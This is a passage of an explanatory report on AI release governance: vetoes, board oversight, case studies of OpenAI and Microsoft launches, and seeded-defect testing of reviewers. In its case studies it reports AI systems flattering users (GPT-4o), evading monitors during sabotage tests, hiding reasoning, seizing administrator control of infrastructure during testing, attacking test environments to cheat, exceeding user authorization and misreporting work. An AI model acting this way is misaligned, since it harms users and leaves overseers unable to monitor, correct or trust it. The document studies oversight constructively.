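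Survey percentages can identify people when a group is small. For this reason, the NRC blacked out survey results from employees who had filed objections. Someone leaked the full page on differing professional opinions to Lochbaum, who argued that it identified nobody. He worked out from figures such as 11% and 22% that nine people had probably answered in 2013. But every result for 2016 was either 0% or 100%, which he admitted could mean that only one person had answered. If so, anyone who knew who that person was would have learned all their answers. A company with one small panel could avoid this by publishing a yearly total instead of a count for each release.

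Totals can't show whether the company answered the objections well, so someone independent of the approver has to read them. A board member or outside reviewer could read them all in an afternoon if objections were as rare as they are at the NRC.

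## Who can stop a release when reviewers object

A written objection has no effect on a launch unless someone has the power to hold the launch. Companies can grant that power in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

If reviewers can only advise, the approver can launch without answering their objections. With an overridable veto, an objection stops the release until leaders formally overrule it. A binding veto stops the release for as long as its holder maintains it. A board with the power to reverse a release can order the company to withdraw the model, but it often learns of the problem only after launch.

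| Power | Who must act to stop the release | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The approver | Before launch | The release goes ahead |
| Overridable veto | A reviewer | Before launch | The release goes ahead, but after an objection it stays blocked until leaders overrule it |
| Binding veto, as a right to object | The veto holder | Before launch | The release goes ahead |
| Binding veto, as a required approval | Nobody | No deadline | The release stays blocked |
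| Power to reverse | The board | After the decision, and before serious harm | The model stays in use |

A veto that leaders can override is still stronger than advice, because overruling it forces someone to make a decision and put their name to it, while ignoring advice takes no effort. None of the seven AI developers' published procedures contains such a veto.

When Anthropic makes a marginal-risk argument, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve explicitly. At OpenAI, reviewers advise and the board can reverse decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the authority to halt any OpenAI release it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). It could stop a launch only if it learns of the problem in time, and OpenAI's published rules don't require the committee to review each release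 first.

### The GPT-4o update that "felt" off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the review.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

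OpenAI considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the sycophantic model for roughly four days.

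OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call", but the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The value of a vague warning depends on how often testers give one about good updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and testers warn about 60% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. A warning then raises the chance of a problem from 10% to only 18%. If testers warn about 5% of the good updates instead, it raises the chance to 57%. OpenAI could probably estimate these rates from its past launches, but it hasn't published them.

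The user trial deserved less weight than it got. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would likely do well in a trial measuring whether users like it. The good ratings didn't really contradict the testers, because a sycophantic model would produce both results.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and user metrics look good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for users to give direct feedback.

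These changes widened the grounds for stopping a release but didn't give testers a veto. A tester with the same hunch today could cite a rule, but someone else would still decide whether the hunch was enough. OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming anyone, so outsiders don't know who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether any asked for a delay.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI considered the GPT-4o testers' doubts, but in an earlier case a company reportedly launched a test without waiting for its reviewers. Microsoft has described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. The board was supposed to review any model that reached certain capability thresholds before the model was first released or used in another product.

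In June 2024, a *New York Times* story republished by the NZ Herald reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that people had told him Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He also said the board found out about the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

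Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarizes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The account of OpenAI's advice rests on the magazine's reporting rather than on Microsoft's confirmation.

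The test produced a warning that someone could have acted on. In February 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot told him that it loved him and wanted to escape its limits as a search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the same misbehaving chatbot months earlier.

Microsoft evidently could run the model without the safety board's approval, whatever formal veto the board had, much as scripts could bypass Jarmak's approval queue. A company can make a veto harder to bypass by withholding the model from the product team until the system has recorded an approval. This is harder to do with another company that already has a copy of the model.

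OpenAI's directors could not intervene either. According to Madhyamam, one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a related episode from the same winter. Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

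Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning the board, according to Fortune (2024). Two directors who joined later rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims about events at the company. They said a law firm's review had found no AI safety concern that required replacing Altman. It is still unclear how much Altman knew about the India test at the time.

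Whichever of these accounts is right, a board that depends on the chief executive for information can't reliably reverse the chief executive's decisions, so reviewers need to be able to notify the board directly.

### GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI was more willing to stop work in response to a warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On August 7, after early tests of a different model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

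OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and expanded its safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

OpenAI stopped the work because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. OpenAI applied the same principle to its monitoring of training and testing. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A release gate could likewise postpone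 a launch by default when a warning is unresolved, though someone would still have to enforce the delay.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

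The evidence on safeguards was also substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, leaving about one in twelve for other filters to catch. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulated tests where the models could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Approved organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

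There were also reasons to wait longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. Whoever approved the release must have concluded that better behavior and stronger safeguards outweighed the loss of visibility. That judgment is defensible, but a careful reviewer could have objected.

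Outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer objected. Neither the September 1 post nor the launch-day overview names an approver, reports a vote by the Safety Advisory Group, or mentions a decision by the board's safety committee, which had the power to halt the launch. The committee may have examined the evidence closely and cleared the model, or it may not have intervened.

No government could veto Astra's release. According to Yeni Şafak, Altman told reporters that Astra went through the White House's voluntary review and that officials requested no changes to its safety measures. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the American review is expressly not an approval, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

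The pause delayed OpenAI's research while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. But he expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended. That same month, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Each company decided for itself whether to pause because there was no outside approver.

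### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two points, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorized, and it fell short in reporting its work to them.

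Jain described a trade-off between a model that gives up at every obstacle and leaves work unfinished, and one that pushes past obstacles and may do things nobody permitted. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was less prone to giving up than earlier models, an improvement users would probably have noticed. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had let users' approval outweigh doubts about the model's behavior.

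The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over behavior problems, though the promise may not have caused it. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by withholding this model, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and the company still had a new flagship to sell.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but noted that they could check little about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to determine how companies make them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the available information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without the test scores and the required standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI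 was being strict or had caught an obvious failure.

| Decision | Main evidence | Who objected | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test results and user ratings; testers' unease | Some expert testers, in vague terms | OpenAI; no individual named | OpenAI launched, withdrew the update within days, and made behavior a ground for blocking |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Reports of strange behavior | OpenAI, reportedly | Microsoft | Wider rollout went ahead |
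| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical hacking ability; stronger safeguards; weaker monitoring | Nobody publicly known | OpenAI; no individual named | Paused work, stricter security, limited access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding authorization; poor reporting of its work | Nobody publicly known | OpenAI; no individual named | OpenAI withheld the model |

OpenAI's later decisions look more cautious than the earlier ones, but four cases are too few to show how often the company listens to objections. A company has much more reason to announce a launch it stopped for safety than one it approved over a reviewer's protest. The public usually hears about an overruled objection only if the product fails visibly or someone talks to a journalist.

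### Staff disputes in 2026

In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it.

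Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also pointed out it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

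The story has many sources for one of its kind, but we can't tell from their number what share of the staff agrees with them. They also mostly described what they feared executives would do, rather than a launch that went ahead over a recorded objection. The division between researchers and managers isn't clear-cut either. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

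Anthropic is right about internal models, so a veto needs to cover internal use as well as public launches. In August, the company described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it to the public. A veto over public launches alone would never apply to such a model. Even if reviewers blocked a launch, the company could keep running the model on its own systems, where it might have access to valuable code and equipment. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, according to its Astra safety overview, but the overview does not name who can waive a bad result.

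Employees who can't stop a release can still resign. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS (2026) reported that he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. A resignation can attract attention, but it also removes a critic from later reviews. OpenAI had lost several safety leaders by August, including its head of safety systems.

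### The case for an independent veto

Reviewers are in a weak position if the person they need to oppose can replace or punish them. OpenAI's advisory group is in this position because leadership chooses its members. Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He believed refusing could cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. According to the NZ Herald, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop the clause from its standard paperwork.

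Independent appointment would deal with part of this problem. The board, or a body like Anthropic's Trust, could choose the veto holder for a fixed term of several years. Only the appointing body could remove the holder, and only for a stated reason such as misconduct. Pay would be in cash and set in advance. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that changes like these can make reports more honest, although it did not test a veto.

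A binding veto also protects a policy when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic once pledged to pause under certain conditions but retreated from that pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* cites this as a reason to doubt that voluntary pauses will last. Anthropic's argument may be right, but Anthropic also benefits from it, which is a reason to have someone else judge it.

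In the opinion column *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. The argument doesn't depend on Altman's character, because even an honest executive can be overconfident about a product they have spent years and billions of dollars developing.

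Some executives might welcome a veto they can't overrule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. With such a veto in place, an executive could simply tell impatient investors that the release isn't theirs to approve. Rivals could still launch, though, so a veto at one company would work better if its competitors had one too.

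### The case for one accountable executive

A single decision-maker can act quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night and began the full withdrawal the next day. If several people had needed to agree, users would have spent longer with a harmful model. Speed is a good reason to let any senior executive withdraw a model alone, but it justifies letting one launch a model alone only when the launch is urgent, such as when it fixes a security flaw.

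Responsibility can also be unclear when several people must approve a release. An executive can blame the committee for a bad launch, and each member can say that the others approved it too. With one approver, the board knows whom to question or dismiss. But companies don't always make clear who decided. OpenAI's written procedure gives the decision to its CEO or a delegate, yet its public accounts of the GPT-4o and Astra releases use "we" and name nobody. An accountable executive should sign the decision and give reasons for rejecting any objection.

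The most serious problem with an independent veto is that its holder may be blamed for a disaster but face no consequences for a delay. Delays can do harm, because a model like Astra can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and holding it back may leave customers with an older, less safe model. CBS News reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration AI official, said the companies themselves should manage any safety risks. He agreed that caution was warranted but said the warnings about AI were "becoming a panic".

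If launching a defective model does nine times as much harm as holding back a sound one, someone who gives full weight to both harms blocks a release when the chance of a defect is above 10%. The other two people in the table each ignore most of one of these harms.

| Decision-maker | Share of harm counted | Share of delay cost counted | Blocks when the chance of a defect is above |
|---|---|---|---|
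| Counts both costs in full | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Executive under pressure to launch | 10% | 100% | 53% |
| Veto holder who pays nothing for delay | 100% | 10% | 1.1% |

Giving this veto holder the final say would prevent the executive's reckless launches, but it would also block every release with a risk between 1.1% and 10%, all of which are worth launching in this example. If most models carry a risk of 2% to 5%, hardly any would be released. A catastrophe would do so much more harm than a delay that even someone who gave full weight to both would block a release at a very low probability of catastrophe, so the veto holder's bias would do less damage.

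Making the executive bear more of the consequences of harm would also narrow the gap. California's fines of up to $1 million do little to achieve this. An executive can lose their job after a disaster, but a successful launch may bring rewards much sooner.

A company could keep one accountable executive and still give reviewers real power by making their veto temporary. An independently appointed reviewer could hold a launch for five working days on grounds of severe harm and send the objection straight to the board. The chief executive could then ask the board to lift the hold, giving written reasons, but the launch would stay blocked until the board voted. If the five reviewers in the earlier example each had this power and the company made twelve launches a year, they would hold up two or three sound releases a year, for a total delay of roughly 13 working days, provided the board voted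 on time.

The directors would still need enough expertise to judge a technical dispute within a week. Some objections would require longer tests, and the board could then extend the hold until the results arrived or permit a limited release to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking capabilities.

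## How to test whether a gate catches problems

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, asked three ethics boards to approve a dangerous medical study it had made up. The GAO invented a company, a lead researcher and a gel called Adhesiabloc that would supposedly help women heal after surgery. Under the plan, someone other than the surgeon would pour a liter of the gel into the patient's abdomen. The plan did not say what 97.5% of the gel was made of. The researcher's forged medical license dated from 1990, in a state where doctors must renew every two years.

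*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that the gel matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in federal guidance. Two boards rejected the study, and *An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* (Meier, 2009) identifies them as Argus and Fox. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The boards asked, among other things, who made the gel, where the operations would take place, and what had happened in the animal tests that the plan mentioned.

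The third board, Coast IRB, approved the study 7 to 0. *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, describes the review. Five of the seven members had medical backgrounds. The doctor primarily responsible for the review called the gel "probably very safe". The fake company had claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the gel, and nobody checked. The chair voted yes without reading the full plan. Coast insisted on one change, rewriting the patients' consent form at a fifth-grade reading level.

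According to its own records, Coast had approved all 356 studies it reviewed over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the figures and said that later audits had overturned some approvals. If each member had independently voted no 1% of the time, there would have been about 25 dissents. But members may have settled their doubts before voting. The fake study was better evidence because it showed what the board did with a bad file.

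Five months after the approval, Congress asked for documents, and Coast's staff worked out within a few hours that the company was fake. In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new patients into ongoing ones, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). It closed soon afterward. The FDA had inspected Coast four times before the test. In a warning letter about the last inspection, it objected to the misuse of a fast-track procedure, but not to members voting on studies they hadn't read. An audit of procedure, like the one Anthropic commissions each year, could also miss this kind of problem.

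### What the undercover test could not settle

GAO picked boards with light paperwork, so its three results are weak evidence about ethics boards in general. Even in a random sample, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. In Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, the head of another commercial board blamed "one bad apple", while the director of an accrediting body thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake. An FDA official told Congress that a real study of this kind would also have needed the FDA's approval.

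GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two federal agencies responsible for overseeing the boards had not assessed how effective they were, as the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* notes. GAO also found that one of the agencies aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. The country has about 2,300 boards, so inspecting them all at that rate would take more than 500 years.

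The test also mixed two kinds of fault, a forgery that all three boards missed and a danger to patients that two of them caught. Dueber said in Coast's defense that nobody had ever sent it a fraudulent study before. That might excuse missing the fake license, but not approving a liter of unidentified liquid. Anyone designing a test for an AI release gate should decide which failure they are looking for. They can use a forged result to test whether reviewers verify what the development team tells them, or an honest but badly designed experiment to test whether reviewers understand it.

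### Planting a defect in an evidence file

A company can test its own gate with less deception by planting a known fault in the review material, a method called seeded-defect testing. The tester first chooses a fault that could plausibly occur. For example, the review material might report that a model's safety filters passed every test, when the team had tested an earlier version of the model. The only clue would be two mismatched version numbers forty pages apart. Past mistakes at the company are a good source because nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched.

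Before anyone opens the file, the tester writes down what will count as a catch. In this case, a reviewer would have to notice the mismatch and either object or ask for the tests to be run again. A remark that the safeguards chapter "seems thin" wouldn't count. It also helps to give the file to an outsider with plenty of time, to check that a careful reader can find the fault.

The tester then puts the fault into a real evidence file, or into a mock file about an invented model, and lets the normal process run with the usual people and deadline. The test should continue until the approver decides, because a reviewer may notice the mismatch and say nothing, or report it and be ignored. Even a refusal may have no effect. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, where work can proceed despite a recorded rejection, from gates where a rejection blocks the next step. With a mock file, the tester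 can check whether a rejection blocks deployment by trying to deploy the rejected model, using a harmless dummy.

Afterward the tester reveals the fault and the panel works out at which step it was missed. If the file was real, the launch has to stay blocked until someone outside the panel confirms that the fault is gone and the reviewers have judged the corrected version. With a real file, a reviewer who finds the planted fault may also stop looking for others, and one who finds a genuine fault may assume it was planted. Mock files avoid these problems, but reviewers may read less carefully if they guess that nothing is at stake.

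The tester also needs files without planted faults. A panel that objects to nine out of ten defective files can barely tell them from sound ones if it also objects to eight out of ten sound files.

Planting several small faults in one file gives a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers miss. If they find eight of ten planted faults and four real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones and missed about one. The estimate will be too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones.

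### False threats in airport baggage

Airports routinely test whether their screeners catch threats. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% and 90%. At many airports, an EU rule requires screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

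Undercover tests of American checkpoints have produced far worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers posing as passengers had got past security in 67 of 70 attempts. An unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2017) put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in the screeners' performance and the equipment.

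The two sets of figures come from different places and measure different things. A false image tests whether a screener recognizes a weapon on a screen, while the undercover testers were trying to get past the whole checkpoint. One of them set off an alarm and still got through with a fake bomb taped to his back, because the pat-down missed it. Similarly, release reviewers could be good at finding errors in an evidence file but never ask whether the company ran the right tests.

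Some false images are also too easy to recognize. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% looked wrong in some way. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags. Reviewers could also recognize a planted error in an evidence file, for instance if its writing style differs from the rest of the page.

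Planted threats may also make people better at finding real ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so reviewers may miss more problems at a gate where most releases are sound. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among many Ls. Only a tenth of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added displays with a known T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the added displays.

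The study is a reason to vary the planted faults, although finding a letter on a screen is very different from reading 200 pages about a model. If a company always plants mismatched version numbers, its reviewers may get better at catching those but not other faults.

### Measuring workload alongside detection

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues proposed combining planted errors with measures of workload. Their framework, which an Australian government department commissioned, covers people who supervise AI agents at work rather than people who approve releases. An organization would set a maximum load for each reviewer and track how long requests wait, how many the reviewer approves per hour, how long each one takes, how often the reviewer escalates or overrides, and what share of planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load got too high, the organization would slow the agents down,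 pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

The measures are more useful together than separately. A falling override rate is ambiguous on its own, but if reviewers still catch most planted errors, the agents have probably improved.

Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses and comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what a reviewer finds with enough time and resources. This could help the people running a release gate decide what to fix. If a panel catches three of ten planted defects before a normal deadline and eight with an extra week, it needs more time. If it catches three either way, it probably needs different people or better evidence.

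The framework doesn't set pass marks for any of these measures. Approvals per hour would mean little at a gate that makes one decision a month, but waiting time and time per file would still be useful there.

### How many planted defects are enough

A gate can catch every defect in a small test and still have a high miss rate. A gate that misses 26% of defects has about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. So when a gate catches all ten planted defects, the company can be 95% confident only that the gate's true miss rate is no higher than 26%.

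| Defects planted, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as | Time needed at four tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 15 months |
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 30 | 10% | 7.5 years |
| 59 | 5% | almost 15 years |

A single miss makes a large difference. If the gate catches nine out of ten, the miss rate could be as high as 39%.

Small tests are much better at exposing a bad gate than at confirming a good one. A gate that misses half of all defects has a 97% chance of missing at least one in a test with five defects. A single GAO study was enough to show that something was badly wrong at Coast.

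Waiting for natural defects would take even longer. Jarmak illustrates this with automated graders. If a sample of 100 ordinary items contains only two defects, one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if the sample contains 40 defects.

All these limits assume that the planted defects resemble real ones. If 40% of real defects are of a kind nobody at the company would think to plant, a gate could catch every planted defect for fifteen years and still miss 40% of the real ones. Someone from outside the company should design at least some of the planted defects.

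### Replays, mock files and pooled results

Even a company that launches a model every month has too few releases to reach 59 tests quickly, and planting a fault in every real file would be unwise. One alternative is to replay past decisions. Reviewers who took no part in the original decision get the evidence file as it stood that day and decide again. OpenAI could do this with the GPT-4o update, leaving out everything it learned after launch. The replays should also include releases that went well, or reviewers will learn to reject every one.

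The main problem is that reviewers remember past releases. Most reviewers at an AI company would recognize the sycophantic GPT-4o within a page. Changing the names and numbers helps a little, but it is better to use near misses that never became public and to test recent hires.

Mock files don't have this problem, but they take work to write and time to read. A panel of five would need at least 350 combined hours to read the files for ten tests if each were as long as the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. Testing single chapters takes less time. At the same reading speed, the panel would need about three to five combined hours for a 20-page chapter and 100 to 150 hours for thirty, which a company could fit into a year. Short chapters don't test whether reviewers know where to look in a long file, so a few full-length tests are still worthwhile.

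Companies could also pool their results. If the seven large developers each ran nine tests a year and caught every defect, one year's 63 results would put the average miss rate below 5%. But the average could hide a bad gate, because if six companies caught every defect and the seventh caught none, the pooled detection rate would still be 86%. Each company's results should therefore also be reported separately, and the tests should be equally difficult. Pooling would probably be most useful for finding kinds of defect that every company misses.

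### Indirect measures and how people game them

Companies already have simpler ways to gauge how closely reviewers look. None of them directly measures how well reviewers catch problems, and people can improve their results on most of them without reviewing any better.

| Measure | Warning sign | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Less time than it takes to read the file | Leave the file open |
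| Questions asked | None, or only about wording | Ask things that the file already answers |
| Conditions imposed | None over many releases | Demand steps the team had already planned |
| Dissent rate | Almost no objections | Take turns objecting |
| Decisions changed | No release ever delayed or altered | Submit a draft with an obvious flaw for reviewers to fix |
| Later incidents | Problems that the evidence file had revealed | Define "incident" narrowly, or don't look |

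Coast would have looked fairly active on several of these. About a week passed between its preliminary and final approvals, and it made its approval conditional on changes. But those changes concerned the wording of a form, while the other boards asked whether the gel was safe. It is therefore better to read the questions and conditions and count only those that could have changed the decision.

A quota for dissent would do harm by making objections less informative. In the earlier examples, one reviewer's objection raised the chance of a defect from 5% to 24%. Suppose that, to meet a quota, the reviewer also objects at random to a fifth of the releases they would otherwise have approved. An objection then raises the chance to only about 9%. The company's dissent rate looks much healthier, but its approver has good reason to take objections less seriously.

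Incidents after release are harder to fake, but they accumulate slowly. In the first example of a gate that distinguishes good releases from defective ones, 2.2% of approved releases were defective, compared with 5% at a rubber-stamp gate. With twelve launches a year, the better gate would have a 77% chance of a year without a defective launch, and the rubber-stamp gate would have a 54% chance. One such year is therefore weak evidence that a gate works, and some defects never cause a visible incident. When an incident occurs, the company should check whether reviewers could have predicted it from the evidence file.

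These measures are most useful for deciding what to examine more closely. If a reviewer's time per file halves, for example, that reviewer's next file is a good place to plant a defect.

### Who could run the tests

A team inside the company, such as Anthropic's stress-testing team, knows best what a realistic fault looks like. But managers who want a good score can choose easy faults or hint that a test is coming. A company can also test itself badly without meaning to. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, found deficiencies in its own covert testing, according to GAO (2019). The Council on Foreign Relations called testing without mandatory fixes "pointless" and criticized the agency's leaders for not checking whether local officials had fixed the problems that tests revealed.

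Airport security also has a more independent tester. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had run eight covert testing audits since 2004. An AI regulator could play a similar part, but it couldn't simply copy GAO's method. Commercial ethics boards accept studies from strangers, while a release gate reviews only the company's own models, so an outsider would need help from inside the company to submit a fake one.

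The most workable arrangement is probably for a board committee to commission the test, an outside evaluator such as METR to design the faults and decide what counts as a catch, and an employee outside the model's development team to plant them. The board and the chief executive would receive the results at the same time, and the evaluator would return a few months later to retest whatever had failed. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. Without that warning, a company's staff might be as angry as Dueber, who accused the government of "extensive fraud" after GAO's test.

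Anthropic's Claude Code experiment was a seeded test of human approval, but it did not test the people who approve the company's models. It is unclear whether any AI company has published a comparable test of its own release gate. A useful report would give the number of defects planted and caught, the general types of defect, and how often reviewers objected to files without defects. The company could keep the specific defects secret until it stopped using them.
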